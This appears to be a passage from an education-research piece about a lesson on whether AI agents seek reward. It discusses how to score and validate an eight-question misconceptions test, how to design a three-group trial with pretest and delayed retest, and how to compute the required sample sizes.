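A student who thinks that every agent seeks reward gets one question right, while a student who thinks that no agent can seek reward gets three right. Guessing gets 2.3 right on average. A demonstration that moved a whole class from the first belief to the second would triple the average score, even though both beliefs are false. Researchers should therefore report how many answers fit each belief, as well as the total score.

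Students will rarely fit one column. Bahr (2026), in *(Mis)conceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the same person may hold contradictory beliefs in different contexts. A student might think that lever agents act from habit and language models seek reward. That student would answer the first question correctly and choose (a) on the last.

### Checking the distractors and the key

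Some of the distractors adapt things people have said. A participant in the maze study set a high reward to get the agent "really excited" about the goal. One of the observers quoted by Hilpert and colleagues thought that the robot seemed to decide randomly. The wrong answer about reward in the bell question comes from a research paper, *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), which describes the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents as "fully determined by the reward". In context, the phrase contrasts these agents with children, who can set their own goals. Taken literally, it is wrong about the two agents in the question, which receive the same reward but may behave differently.

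The other distractors are guesses. Mannila and colleagues collected data from non-experts before writing theirs, then refined the questions with experts and non-experts. A similar check here could start by giving 20 or 30 students the questions without options and comparing their answers with the table. The question about Elm Street probably needs this check most. Someone who thinks every agent seeks reward could well choose Elm Street, reasoning that the program now expects more points there, and would get the question right.

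The answer key also needs checking. Bahr's list of misunderstandings about AI includes the belief that AI can generalise like humans, and the correction describes today's leading models as "just stochastic parrots with good marketing". Many researchers would dispute that, and a student who disagreed would not be showing a misconception. To avoid a similar problem, the key for the language model question counts as correct only what both Turner and Redwood Research could accept. Whether programs can have goals also depends partly on what "goal" means. Students who reject the word but expect the maze agent to go to the blue door should get the mark, so the maze question asks only where the agent will go.

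*The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) recommends giving such tests with little or no consequence for students, because the tests are meant to reveal people's assumptions, not measure their ability. The eight questions should therefore not count towards a grade, and teachers should not practise them in class.

### Comparing three groups

A trial could randomly assign students to three groups. All three would have the same introduction, and at the end they would read the same page and write predictions. The groups would differ only in how they spent the 70 minutes in between.

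- The text group reads descriptions of all six runs, stopping to predict each result before turning the page.
- The persistence group watches only the first run of each pair, and then watches it again with different numbers.
- The paired group has the full lesson.

Comparing the paired group with the text group would show what watching the runs adds to reading about them. The comparison is demanding because the text group also gets the refutations and makes the predictions. Comparing the paired group with the persistence group would show what students lose when a teacher leaves out the limiting cases.

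Students would take the test right after the lesson and again six weeks later, with new objects and numbers so that they can't rely on remembered answers. The later result should be the main one, because students may go back to their old explanation once they forget the runs. Bahr warns that ideas about AI can survive a single lesson. Danielson and colleagues, however, found that the delay before a test did not explain differences in how well refutation texts worked.

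A pretest would show what students believed before the lesson, but it might also teach them something. Danielson and colleagues discuss the possibility that a pretest brings the misconception to mind, which is part of what a refutation does. They mention an experiment in which people who took a pretest had an advantage, although refutation texts helped with or without one. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the pretest to a random half of each group.

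The size of the groups depends on the difference that researchers want to detect. A medium effect is conventionally half a standard deviation, or d = 0.5. That is more than the average of 0.37 for refutation texts. It is less than the 0.88 that *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education* (2024) reports for teaching that moves a concept into a different category, as lessons on emergent processes do with diffusion. The number of students needed in each group is roughly

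$$n=\frac{2\,(z_1+z_2)^2}{d^2}.$$

z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real effect. With two planned comparisons, each tested at the 2.5% level, z₁ is 2.24. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, z₂ is 0.84. The formula gives 76, and a small correction for estimating the spread of the scores raises this to 78. If a fifth of the students miss the retest, the trial has to start with more students.

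| Effect to detect | Students per group at the retest | Students per group at the start | Total at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 78 | 98 | 294 |
| 0.37 | 141 | 177 | 531 |

These figures assume that researchers assign students individually. If they assigned whole classes of 25, and a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, each group would need 3.4 times as many students, or about 265 at the retest for a medium effect. Running the lesson from a script on individual laptops would avoid this increase, because students in the same room could be in different groups. But a teacher could not then respond to what students say, which may be an important part of the lesson.

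If the paired group did no better than the text group, teachers could skip the programming and hand out the text. It would be more worrying if the persistence group gave fewer "every agent" answers than the text group but more "no agent can" answers. Teachers would then have good reason to stop showing an agent that carries on without reward unless they also have time to show one that doesn't.
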